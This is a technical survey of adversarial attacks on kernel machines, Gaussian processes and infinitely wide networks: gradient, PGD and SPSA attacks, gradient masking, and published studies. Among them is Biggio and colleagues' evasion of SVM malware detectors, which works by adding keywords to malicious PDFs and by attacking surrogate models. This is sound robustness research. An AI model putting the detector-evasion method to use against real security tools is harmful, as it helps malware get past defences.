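# Adversarial vulnerability of kernel machines, Gaussian processes and infinitely wide neural networks

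## Fixed-kernel models and the question they help to answer

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, a classifier labels a photograph correctly until an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2014, and researchers still disagree about its cause. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, list several candidate causes: networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, images have a very large number of dimensions, models have too little capacity, or datasets contain spurious correlations. One widespread view is that networks rely on patterns that really predict the label but that an imperceptible change can reverse.

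A network has to pick up such patterns somehow, so one obvious possible cause of adversarial vulnerability is feature learning, in which training changes the network's internal representation of its inputs to suit the task. But kernel machines, Gaussian processes and (in a mathematical limit) very wide neural networks do not learn features. They predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs, using a measure of similarity that stays fixed throughout training. They are also simple enough that their predictions, and often the attacks on them, can be written as explicit formulas.

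### Budgets, robust accuracy and attacks

A score-based classifier computes a score $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a single score $f(x)$ is enough, and its sign is the prediction. An attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, subject to a budget $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Two common choices of norm are $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any one coordinate, and $\ell_2$, the Euclidean length of the change.

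What an attacker can do with a given budget depends on the norm used to measure it. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 784 pixels by up to about 0.03. Changing every pixel by the full amount moves the image by an $\ell_2$ distance of $28 \times 8/255 \approx 0.88$. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.88 allows the same change, but it also allows the attacker to turn one black pixel nearly white.

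Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker has used the budget. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ra}_\varepsilon(f) = 1 - \mathbb{P}\{\exists\, \delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\ \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \ne y\}.$$

Since the attacker can always choose $\delta = 0$, robust accuracy never exceeds ordinary accuracy. Nobody can try every $\delta$, so in practice an attack searches for one that causes an error, which gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the search fails on 60 of 100 test images, robust accuracy on those 100 images is at most 60%, and a better search might lower that bound.

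Most attacks look for the $\delta$ that raises the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ the most. For small $\delta$ the loss changes by roughly $\delta \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, and under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the best choice is to move every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)).$$

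This is the one-step gradient attack, or fast gradient sign method, of Goodfellow and colleagues. Its predicted gain is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best step follows the gradient and gains $\varepsilon$ times its Euclidean length. When $d$ coordinates have gradients of similar size, the sum is larger than the length by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, so many invisible changes can add up to a large gain. The explanations from near-linearity and high dimension rely on this effect.

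Real models are nonlinear, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and, after each one, moves the input back to the nearest point inside the budget. For $\ell_\infty$, this means clipping the change in each coordinate to the budget.

Both methods are white-box attacks, because the attacker needs the model's internals to compute gradients. A black-box attacker only submits inputs and reads outputs. One option is to estimate the gradient from the outputs. The SPSA method (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) draws a vector $\Delta$ of random signs, evaluates the loss at $x + a\Delta$ and $x - a\Delta$ for a small $a$, and uses

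$$\hat{g} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + a\Delta, y) - \mathcal{L}(x - a\Delta, y)}{2a}\, \Delta,$$

averaged over many draws. Another option is to craft the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Running a black-box attack next to a white-box one also helps to expose gradient masking, in which uninformative gradients make a gradient-based attack fail although adversarial examples exist nearby.

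### Kernels and kernel machines

A kernel is a function $K(x, z)$ that scores the similarity of two inputs and equals an inner product of feature vectors, $K(x,z) = \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(z) \rangle$. The map $\Phi$ may lead into a space with enormously many dimensions, even infinitely many. As Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, explain, a method that uses the data only through inner products never has to compute $\Phi$ at all, since the kernel supplies the numbers directly. Four kernels recur in work on robustness:

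| Kernel | $K(x,z)$ |
|---|---|
| Linear | $\langle x, z \rangle$ |
| Polynomial of degree $p$ | $(\langle x, z \rangle + c)^p$, with $c \ge 0$ |
| Gaussian, or RBF (radial basis function) | $\exp(-\lVert x-z \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ |
| Laplacian | $\exp(-\lVert x-z \rVert / \sigma)$ |

The polynomial kernel shows how features can hide inside a formula. With two coordinates, $p = 2$ and $c = 0$,

$$\langle x, z\rangle^2 = x_1^2 z_1^2 + 2x_1x_2z_1z_2 + x_2^2z_2^2,$$

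which is the inner product of the vectors $(x_1^2, x_1x_2, x_2x_1, x_2^2)$ and $(z_1^2, z_1z_2, z_2z_1, z_2^2)$. For the 784-pixel image the same kernel compares 614,656 products of pixel pairs at the cost of a single 784-term sum. So a kernel machine does have features, and can have a great many. What it lacks is any way to change them in response to the labels.

The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels give 1 for identical inputs and fall towards 0 as the inputs separate. Their length scale $\sigma$ sets how fast. The Gaussian is smooth everywhere, while the Laplacian has a sharp peak at $x = z$. (Conventions differ. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, for instance, leave out the factor of 2 in the Gaussian, so a length scale from one paper may need converting before it means the same thing in another.)

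Each kernel comes with its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It contains all weighted sums of the form $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$, together with their limits, and the size of such a sum is its RKHS norm:

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j K(x_i, x_j).$$

For the linear kernel $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$, and the norm is just the length of $w$. In general a small norm means a smooth function, and the reason bears directly on robustness. In an RKHS the value $f(x)$ equals the inner product of $f$ with the function $K(\cdot, x)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

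$$|f(x) - f(z)| \le \|f\| \sqrt{K(x,x) + K(z,z) - 2K(x,z)}.$$

For the Gaussian kernel, the square root is at most $\|x - z\|/\sigma$, so a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon$ can change the score by at most $\|f\|\,\varepsilon/\sigma$. A longer length scale does not always help, because the norm also depends on the kernel. A function that must separate two nearby training points may need a far larger norm when the kernel is wide.

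Training a kernel machine means looking for the function in this space that minimises a loss on the training data plus a penalty that grows with the norm. The search space can be infinite-dimensional, but the answer has a finite form. By the representer theorem, every minimiser is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i K(x, x_i),$$

a weighted sum of similarities to the $n$ training inputs. The proof takes only a few steps. Split any candidate $f$ into a part built from the functions $K(\cdot, x_1), \dots, K(\cdot, x_n)$ and a part orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal part is zero at every training input, because its value at $x_i$ is its inner product with $K(\cdot, x_i)$. It cannot affect the loss, then, but it does add to the norm, so dropping it always improves the objective. Nothing in the argument depends on which loss one picks, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) accordingly states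 the theorem for an arbitrary loss.

Support vector machines, kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression differ only in their loss function. For labels $\pm 1$, a support vector machine uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - yf(x))$, ridge regression the square loss $(y - f(x))^2$, and logistic regression the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-yf(x)})$. For a correctly classified training point with $yf(x) = 2$, the hinge loss is 0, the logistic loss is about 0.13, and the square loss is 1, since ridge regression penalises a score for overshooting its target. The hinge loss is flat when $yf(x) > 1$, which is why many of a support vector machine's coefficients $\alpha_i$ are exactly zero. The training inputs with nonzero coefficients are its support vectors. With the square loss, the coefficients have an exact solution, $\alpha = (\mathbf{K} + n\lambda I)^{-1} Y$, where $\mathbf{K}$ is the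 matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $Y$ the vector of labels and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty.

An attacker can treat all of them alike. With a Gaussian kernel the gradient of the score is

$$\nabla f(x) = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i)\,(x - x_i),$$

so anyone who has the coefficients and the training inputs they belong to can run a one-step attack or PGD exactly as on a neural network.

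### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution on functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the kernel supplies the covariances: values at similar inputs vary together, values at dissimilar inputs vary almost independently. Given training labels that equal the function plus Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, and a prior mean of zero, the updated distribution is again a Gaussian process. Its mean and variance at a new input $x$ are

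$$\bar{m}(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (\mathbf{K} + s^2 I)^{-1} Y, \qquad \bar{v}(x) = K(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (\mathbf{K} + s^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}(x),$$

where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs.

For example, with a single training point labelled 1, a Gaussian kernel and $s^2 = 0.1$, the kernel value at a distance of one length scale is 0.61, the posterior mean is 0.55 and the variance is 0.67. At three length scales, the mean has dropped to 0.01 and the variance is almost 1, its value before any data. Far from the data, the model therefore returns to its prior, with high uncertainty. The variance formula does not include the labels $Y$, so for a given kernel and noise level, uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs lie.

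The posterior mean is the kernel ridge regression solution with $\lambda = s^2/n$, an equivalence that *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) traces to Kimeldorf and Wahba's work of 1970. A Gaussian process therefore makes the same prediction as a kernel machine and adds a measure of uncertainty, the posterior standard deviation. This quantity also has a meaning without probabilities. The same paper shows that, in the noise-free case, the posterior standard deviation at $x$ is the largest prediction error that any function of RKHS norm 1 could cause there.

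### Wide networks as kernel machines

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes two limits that connect neural networks to fixed-kernel models. In both, the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, with the weights scaled in the standard way so that the output stays finite.

Before training, a network with random weights is a random function. Its output sums contributions from its hidden units, and by the central limit theorem this sum becomes Gaussian as the width grows. In the limit of infinite width, the network is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

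Training leads to a different kernel. In a very wide network each weight needs to move only slightly to change the output a lot, so the network $f(x; w)$ stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights. What matters then is how strongly a weight change that alters the output at $z$ also alters the output at $x$, and the inner product of the two parameter gradients measures exactly this:

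$$K_t(x, z) = \langle \nabla_w f(x; w_t), \nabla_w f(z; w_t) \rangle.$$

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It changes with the training time $t$ in a finite network but, as Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018, stays constant in the infinite-width limit.

The constant kernel makes training solvable by hand. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, train on the squared loss with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The chain rule gives

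$$\frac{d}{dt} f_t(x) = -\frac{1}{n} K(x, X)\,(f_t(X) - Y),$$

where $X$ stands for all training inputs. On the training inputs themselves, the remaining error shrinks at a rate set by the matrix $K(X,X)$, and after time $t$ it equals $e^{-tK(X,X)/n}\,Y$ if the network starts with an output of zero. Putting this back into the equation and integrating gives the prediction at any input:

$$f_t(x) = K(x, X)\, K(X,X)^{-1} \left( I - e^{-tK(X,X)/n} \right) Y.$$

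Everything to the right of $K(x, X)$ is a vector of $n$ coefficients, so the infinitely wide network has the representer form at each moment of training. Hou and colleagues make the starting output zero by subtracting two identical copies of the network from each other at initialisation. Without this step, the formula gives the mean prediction over random initialisations, as Tsilivis and Kempe note.

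The network learns fastest the components of the labels that lie along eigenvectors of $K(X,X)$ with large eigenvalues. By time $t$, training has fitted a fraction $1 - e^{-t\mu/n}$ of the component with eigenvalue $\mu$. If one eigenvalue is a hundred times another, then by the time the network has fitted 95% of the component with the larger eigenvalue, it has fitted only about 3% of the other. Stopping early therefore leaves the low-eigenvalue part of the labels mostly unlearned, much as a ridge penalty would. As $t$ goes to infinity, the exponential vanishes and the network converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, the function of smallest RKHS norm that fits every training label exactly, including any noise.

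For networks with the common ReLU activation, $\max(u, 0)$, the kernel itself has a closed form. Write $\tilde{x}$ for the input with an extra coordinate of 1, and $u$ for the cosine of the angle between $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{z}$. With one hidden layer the expression that Hou and colleagues use reduces to

$$K(x,z) = \|\tilde{x}\| \|\tilde{z}\| \left( u\,\kappa_0(u) + \kappa_1(u) \right) + 1,$$

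$$\kappa_0(u) = \frac{\pi - \arccos u}{\pi}, \qquad \kappa_1(u) = \frac{\sqrt{1-u^2} + u(\pi - \arccos u)}{\pi},$$

and deeper networks compose the same two functions. Only lengths and angles of the inputs appear in it. No label does, and neither does any other training point.

How far this carries over to networks of finite width depends on the gap between the network and its kernel limit. Hou and colleagues quote a bound on this gap that shrinks like $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$, where $m$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. This rate is slow, since halving the bound takes a network 4,096 times as wide, ignoring the logarithm. But it is only an upper bound, and the true gap may shrink much faster. For adversarial questions, it is more useful that the bound holds at all training times and for all inputs in the domain at once, including perturbed ones.

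### Lazy training and feature learning

Training in which the weights barely move from their random start goes by the name of lazy training, or the kernel regime. The opposite is feature learning, also called the rich regime. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) separates two definitions that are easy to run together. On the weaker one, a network learns features if its tangent kernel changes noticeably during training. On the stricter one, the kernel must also come to fit the task better, which one can measure by the alignment

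$$A = \frac{Y^\top \mathbf{K}\, Y}{\|\mathbf{K}\|\,\|Y\|^2}.$$

Alignment is 1 for a kernel that gives $+1$ to every pair of training inputs with the same label and $-1$ to every other pair, and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a kernel that gives 0 to every pair of distinct inputs. A network's kernel could change a lot during training without moving towards the first kernel, and the network would then count as learning features only in the weak sense.

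Whether a network trains in the lazy or the rich regime depends on more than its width. Large random starting weights push a network towards lazy training, according to *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), and *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) explains that even an infinitely wide network learns features under a different scaling of weights and learning rates. Results about "infinitely wide networks" in the NTK sense therefore apply to one way of taking the limit, and Lavie and colleagues point out that networks in practice often operate far from it. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that different architectures, objectives and initialisations can all produce rich learning but favour different kinds of features. The distinction between fixed kernels and feature learning is also a little blurred, because choosing a kernel's length scale by accuracy on held-out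 data adapts the kernel to the task, if only by a single number.

Fixed-kernel models can help test whether adversarial vulnerability requires feature learning. If a model whose kernel stays fixed throughout training classifies ordinary inputs well but fails under perturbations about as small as those that fool a trained network, then feature learning is not necessary for the vulnerability. Feature learning might still make a model more or less fragile, or determine which perturbations work. Testing for these effects requires experiments that change the kernel while keeping the data and the attack the same. A fixed-kernel model that resists attack would be much weaker evidence, because its resistance might come from a smoother function or a weak attack rather than from the absence of feature learning.

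## Gradient attacks on support vector machines with RBF and polynomial kernels

Support vector machines (SVMs) were popular in the early 2010s for detecting malware and spam, whose creators want to evade detection. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked such detectors by gradient descent in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. Earlier work on evasion had covered linear classifiers and a few others with simple decision regions, but not SVMs with nonlinear kernels. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) presented the attack again as part of a general method for testing the security of classifiers.

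### Descending the score

An SVM usually adds a constant offset $b$ to the weighted sum of kernel values, so its score is $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i) + b$. Suppose that a positive score means "malicious". The attacker has a malicious file with features $x^0$ and looks for a modified version with the lowest possible score:

$$\min_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}.$$

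Any file with a negative score would get past the detector, but a defender could catch one with a barely negative score by moving the threshold slightly. The attack therefore pushes the score as low as the budget $d_{\max}$ allows. It uses projected gradient descent on the score instead of the loss, takes steps of fixed length, and stops when the objective no longer falls.

Descent on the score alone can go wrong, because the score means little in regions without training data. With a Gaussian kernel, all the kernel values vanish far from the training inputs, so the score there is $b$. If $b$ is negative, the attacker only has to move away from the malicious training files, in any direction. If $b$ is positive, the attacker has to reach the region where the legitimate files lie, and far from the training data the score is too flat for descent to find it.

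Biggio and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second term to the objective:

$$\min_x \; f(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i \,:\, x_i \text{ legitimate}} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

The sum runs over $n$ files that the detector accepts as legitimate, and it estimates how densely such files lie around $x$. The bandwidth $h$ sets how far each file's influence reaches, and $\lambda$ weights the whole term. With $\lambda > 0$, the attack moves $x$ toward regions dense with legitimate files. Biggio and colleagues compare this to mimicry attacks on network monitors. The path is less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

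The attack so far assumes that the attacker knows $f$. In a second scenario, the attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm, but not the trained model or its training data. The attacker collects a separate set of files, labels them by querying the detector, trains a surrogate SVM on them and runs gradient descent on the surrogate's score instead.

### Input gradients and what the kernel does to them

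The attack needs only the gradient of the score. With a Gaussian kernel, as before, each training input $x_i$ adds $-\alpha_i K(x, x_i)(x - x_i)/\sigma^2$ to it. For the polynomial kernel, $\langle x, x_i \rangle + c$ has gradient $x_i$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x K(x,x_i) = p\,(\langle x, x_i\rangle + c)^{p-1}\, x_i.$$

(Papers on SVMs usually write the Gaussian kernel as $\exp(-\gamma\|x-z\|^2)$, so $\gamma = 1/2\sigma^2$, and a large $\gamma$ means a short length scale.)

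In the Gaussian case, a training input at distance $D$ contributes to the gradient a vector of length $(D/\sigma^2)\,e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}$, multiplied by the input's weight. Before weighting, this length peaks at $0.61/\sigma$ when $D = \sigma$, then falls to $0.033/\sigma$ at $D = 3\sigma$ and about $2 \times 10^{-21}/\sigma$ at $D = 10\sigma$. When the length scale $\sigma$ is long, many training inputs of both classes contribute, and the direction of the attack changes little along the way. When it is short, only the nearest training inputs contribute much. For a correctly classified input, these mostly belong to its own class, so the gradient gives a direction away from that class but not one toward the other.

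A polynomial kernel has no such decay. At degree 1 the gradient is the same everywhere, so the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget in one step. At a higher degree $p$, each training input $x_i$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to a factor $(\langle x, x_i\rangle + c)^{p-1}$. With $c = 0$, doubling the inner product doubles this factor at degree 2 and multiplies it by 512 at degree 10. As the degree rises, a few training inputs that resemble $x$ therefore come to dominate the gradient, and its direction changes as $x$ moves.

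Part of the gradient at high degree also doesn't help the attacker. When $c = 0$ and $b = 0$, scaling the whole input by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the score by $s^p$, so the score shrinks quickly but never changes sign. A steep gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that the boundary is close.

### Digits and malicious PDF files

The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. An SVM with a linear kernel was trained on 100 images to distinguish 3s from 7s. The attacker started with a 3 and could change it by 5,000 grey levels in total, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. Without the density term, the SVM soon misclassified the 3 as a 7, though the altered image looked only faintly like a 7. With the density term at $\lambda = 10$, the image became a visible blend of the two digits.

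The main experiment tested a detector of malicious PDF files. Keywords in a PDF mark the types of the objects inside it, and the detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. Removing an object tends to corrupt a file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in all. The data were 500 malicious files from the public Contagio collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web, half of them for training. Biggio and colleagues set the detection threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then counted the malicious files it missed.

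Adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to evade the linear SVM in almost every case. Because the gradient of a linear score is constant, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, until it reached that keyword's upper limit. SVMs with an RBF kernel were somewhat more robust, but they failed in the same way as the number of added keywords grew. Attacks that used a surrogate trained on only 100 files worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge. According to a later survey, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), these were the first results to show that nonlinear malware detectors can be vulnerable at test time, contrary to an earlier report.

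How much of the RBF kernel's advantage was real? The density term gives a way to tell. It makes the attacker's path less direct, and on the linear SVM it lowered the success rate, as one would expect. On the RBF SVM with $\gamma = 1$, an attacker with full knowledge succeeded significantly more often with the term than without it. The plain attack must therefore have been missing evasions that existed within the budget, and some of the apparent security came from that. (For attacks through a surrogate, Biggio and colleagues saw no significant gain.)

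The effect was stronger for neural networks. Under the plain attack they looked much more robust than the SVMs, because their scores were so flat away from the boundary that gradient descent never got started for many files. Many of those attacks succeeded once the density term was added, so the plain attack alone would have overstated the networks' robustness.

The successful evasions are solid evidence that a fixed-kernel model can be easy to fool. They bear less directly on adversarial examples in the usual sense, because adding ten keywords to a file is not comparable to adding a faint pattern to a photograph.

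### A boundary that the gradient hides

Gradient masking can arise in a kernel machine without anyone intending it, and two training points are enough to show how. Put one at $+1$ with weight $+1$ and the other at $-1$ with weight $-1$, and use a Gaussian kernel with no offset:

$$f(x) = e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2} - e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

By symmetry the boundary lies at 0 for every $\sigma$. The input $x = 1$ always needs a change of 1 to reach it, so its robustness does not depend on the length scale at all. But its gradient does. The first term is at its peak and contributes nothing, which leaves

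$$f'(1) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, e^{-2/\sigma^2}.$$

Dividing the score by the gradient gives the distance to the boundary that a linear approximation would predict:

| $\sigma$ | Score at $x = 1$ | Gradient at $x = 1$ | Predicted distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.0027 | 370 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | $1 \times 10^{-20}$ | $1 \times 10^{20}$ | 1 |

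At $\sigma = 0.2$, an attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient fails. The first step is so small that double-precision arithmetic rounds it away, so $x$ stays at exactly 1. Someone who evaluated the model with this attack would conclude that it is extremely robust.

Steps of a fixed length, as in Biggio and colleagues' algorithm, solve the problem at exactly $x = 1$, since the tiny gradient still has the right sign. At $x = 1.001$, however, the gradient is $-0.025$, which is far from tiny but has the wrong sign, so rescaling it cannot help. From there the score falls fastest to the right, away from the training point at $+1$, and an attacker who moves that way can go on forever while the score approaches 0 without crossing it.

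A black-box attack can also miss the failure. SPSA, which Yadav and colleagues used in 2026 to check for gradient masking, compares the outputs at two points on either side of the input. At $x = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, probes at 0.99 and 1.01 return the same score to within rounding error, so the estimated gradient is also zero. Probes at $-0.5$ and 2.5 show that the score falls to the left. A simpler check for a kernel machine is to search for a sign change along the line from the input to a training point of the other class. This needs no gradients and here finds the boundary at once. The crossing it finds may not be the nearest one, so it gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A lower bound requires a proof, in the form of a certified radius.

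### Short length scales and a second attack

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured this effect on real data. They trained SVMs with RBF kernels of various length scales on MNIST, on a second set of digits (USPS, from scanned envelopes) and on Spambase, a collection of emails. An attack counted as a success if the SVM got the altered input wrong within 30 steps. These are some of their results for images of the digit 1 that the attacker wanted an MNIST classifier to read as 2, with $\gamma$ converted to $\sigma$:

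| $\gamma$ | $\sigma$ | Accuracy | Attack success | Support vectors near the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 68.4% |
| 0.125 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Halving the length scale from 2 to 1 made the attack almost useless and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The attack always succeeded against linear SVMs on the same digits. Its success rate dropped similarly on the other digit pairs and less sharply on Spambase. These drops remained when Han and Rubinstein capped both the total change and the change to any one pixel.

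Their explanation is in the last column, which gives the share of support vectors that have a support vector of the opposite class within a distance of $2/\sqrt{\gamma}$, or about $2.8\sigma$. When the share is low, a gap wider than the kernel's reach separates the classes, and the descent gets stuck in the gap or turns away. The two-point machine fits this explanation. Its support vectors are 2 apart, which is within that distance at $\sigma = 1$ but not at $\sigma = 0.5$, and the gradient drops a hundredfold between those two values.

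Han and Rubinstein concluded that carefully reducing the smoothness of the kernel makes an SVM more robust to the gradient-descent attack. The last part of that sentence matters, because in the same paper they also designed a better attack. With ten digit classes, plain descent lowers the top score $f_1$, but where the kernel is narrow it may lower the runner-up $f_2$ as well and never change their order. Their gradient-quotient attack lowers the ratio $f_1/f_2$ instead. It moves along

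$$-\nabla \frac{f_1}{f_2} = \frac{f_1 \nabla f_2 - f_2 \nabla f_1}{f_2^2},$$

so the step raises the second class's score while it lowers the first's.

The two-point machine shows why a ratio should work so much better. If its two terms are treated as separate class scores, both decay exponentially, but most of the decay cancels in their ratio, $e^{2x/\sigma^2}$. The logarithm of this ratio is $2x/\sigma^2$, a straight line with slope 50 at $\sigma = 0.2$, so following its slope leads to the boundary from every starting point, including 1.001.

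On ten-class MNIST with $\gamma = 0.5$, plain gradient descent succeeded on about 24% of test images. The gradient-quotient attack succeeded on 100%, for each of five SVMs trained on different parts of the data. This held for every $\gamma$ tried from 0.01 to 10. The attack's average total change to an image was about 18, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which is about what plain descent needed when it worked. Plain descent therefore failed on most images because the attack was weak, not because these SVMs were robust.

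For some other models, the question remains open. With two classes, one score is the negative of the other, which makes the ratio useless, so there is no second attack to compare with the 1.5% in the table. On USPS, the new attack raised success only from 38.2% to 71.2%. Han and Rubinstein found that the runner-up's score was always negative there, so lowering the ratio does not necessarily bring the two scores closer together. They also took the lower figure as some support for their view that a wide gap between classes makes a model more robust, but the result cannot establish this because the attack has a known defect.

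Some attempts to get MNIST digits misclassified as 0 also failed because of a negative score. Turning the digit into a 6 first and then targeting 0 doubled the success rate, so at least some of those failures were due to the path the attack took.

Yadav and colleagues leave out the second attack when they review this work, and mention only the finding from the first, that reduced smoothness substantially increases robustness.

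The new attack also transferred, with perturbations crafted on one RBF SVM fooling another, trained on different MNIST images, in 65% to 72% of cases. However, the success rates and the average change of 18 don't give a robust accuracy under any of the usual budgets. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows a larger total change on these images, about 25, but only if the attacker spreads it thinly over all 784 pixels.

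### The smallest change that works

Another approach is to drop the budget and look for the shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary. Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, minimise $\|r\|_2^2$ subject to $f(x + r) \le -\tau$, for an input with a positive score and a tiny margin $\tau > 0$. At a solution two conditions hold,

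$$2r + \mu \nabla f(x + r) = 0, \qquad f(x+r) = -\tau,$$

for some $\mu > 0$. With $d$ input coordinates this is a system of $d + 1$ equations in $d + 1$ unknowns, and Su and Li hand it to a general-purpose equation solver.

The first condition puts $r$ along the gradient at the point where the perturbation ends, not where it starts. In the two-point machine at $\sigma = 0.2$, the gradient at the boundary is about 0.0002, which is still small but about $10^{16}$ times the gradient at $x = 1$.

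On 366 MNIST images of zeros and ones, the fooling rate (the share of inputs whose predicted class changed) reached 100% when the margin exceeded $10^{-5}$ for the linear kernel, $10^{-6}$ for the RBF kernel and $10^{-7}$ for the polynomial kernel. With smaller margins, rounding in the solver presumably left some inputs just short of the boundary. The fooling rate also reached 100% for an RBF SVM that classified CIFAR-10 images as dogs or trucks.

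A fooling rate of 100% shows only that the solver works, because a successful perturbation always exists when its size is unlimited. Su and Li prove this by replacing the input with a correctly classified training input of the other class. The length of the perturbations would measure robustness, but only as an upper estimate of the distance to the boundary, since the two conditions can also hold at points that are not the nearest.

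Su and Li provide better evidence with CIFAR-10 images that look essentially unchanged to the eye after the attack but are misclassified by the RBF SVM. These examples show that the SVM is vulnerable to imperceptible changes, whatever results other attacks might have produced, but they are too few to show how common the vulnerability is.

When they increased $\gamma$ or the polynomial degree, the perturbation looked more and more like the digit under attack. We would expect this from the gradient formulas, since in both cases the training inputs most similar to $x$ gain weight in the sum.

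In the MIT master's thesis *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Tony Wang (2021) compared kernel classifiers with neural networks and found that they are "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues report that the kernel classifiers were SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels. Wang also found theoretical evidence that ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy are more likely than not to be misaligned, and concluded that anyone who wants a robust classifier has to aim for one explicitly, through the choice of model family or through training.

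Gradient masking makes models look more robust than they are, so it cannot explain why Wang's models looked fragile. Wang's result is therefore evidence that the vulnerability does not require feature learning. But the result holds for particular kernels, length scales and budgets, and five years later Yadav and colleagues found that Gaussian kernel machines were robust when properly tuned.

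## A 2026 comparison of kernel machines with neural networks

In 2026 Yadav and colleagues compared far more models than Wang had and concluded, contrary to Wang, that as the perturbation budget grows, kernel machines lose accuracy more slowly than neural networks with ordinary training. If that is right, feature learning may not be necessary for vulnerability but could still increase it.

### Models, tuning and attacks

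The main experiments used three ten-class datasets of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images: FashionMNIST (clothes), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of the MNIST digit dataset). Smaller experiments used SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and three tabular datasets.

Yadav and colleagues trained kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and SVMs, each with a Gaussian and a Laplacian kernel. They also trained random features models and recursive feature machines, which are kernel machines that learn features. The neural networks were LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and fully connected networks with two to five layers, each with and without adversarial training. They also used WideResNet-28-10, a much larger convolutional network, to check the effect of size.

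They attacked the model in each family that had the highest clean accuracy on validation data. This rule prevents models from being chosen for their robustness, but it does not make clean accuracy equal across families. The hyperparameter searches also differed. For ridge regression and SVMs, they covered length scales from 0.05 to 6 and a range of penalties. For logistic regression, they covered only four length scales, from 0.5 to 4, and a learning rate instead of a penalty.

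Yadav and colleagues used two white-box attacks to try to raise the cross-entropy loss, the multiclass form of the logistic loss. One was PGD with 100 steps of a tenth of the budget each. The other was APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size and is part of the standard AutoAttack ensemble. They report the lower of the two robust accuracies, and they used SPSA to look for gradient masking. For tabular data they used CaFA (cost-aware feasible attack), which changes a record and then uses a logic solver to make sure the result still obeys constraints mined from the data.

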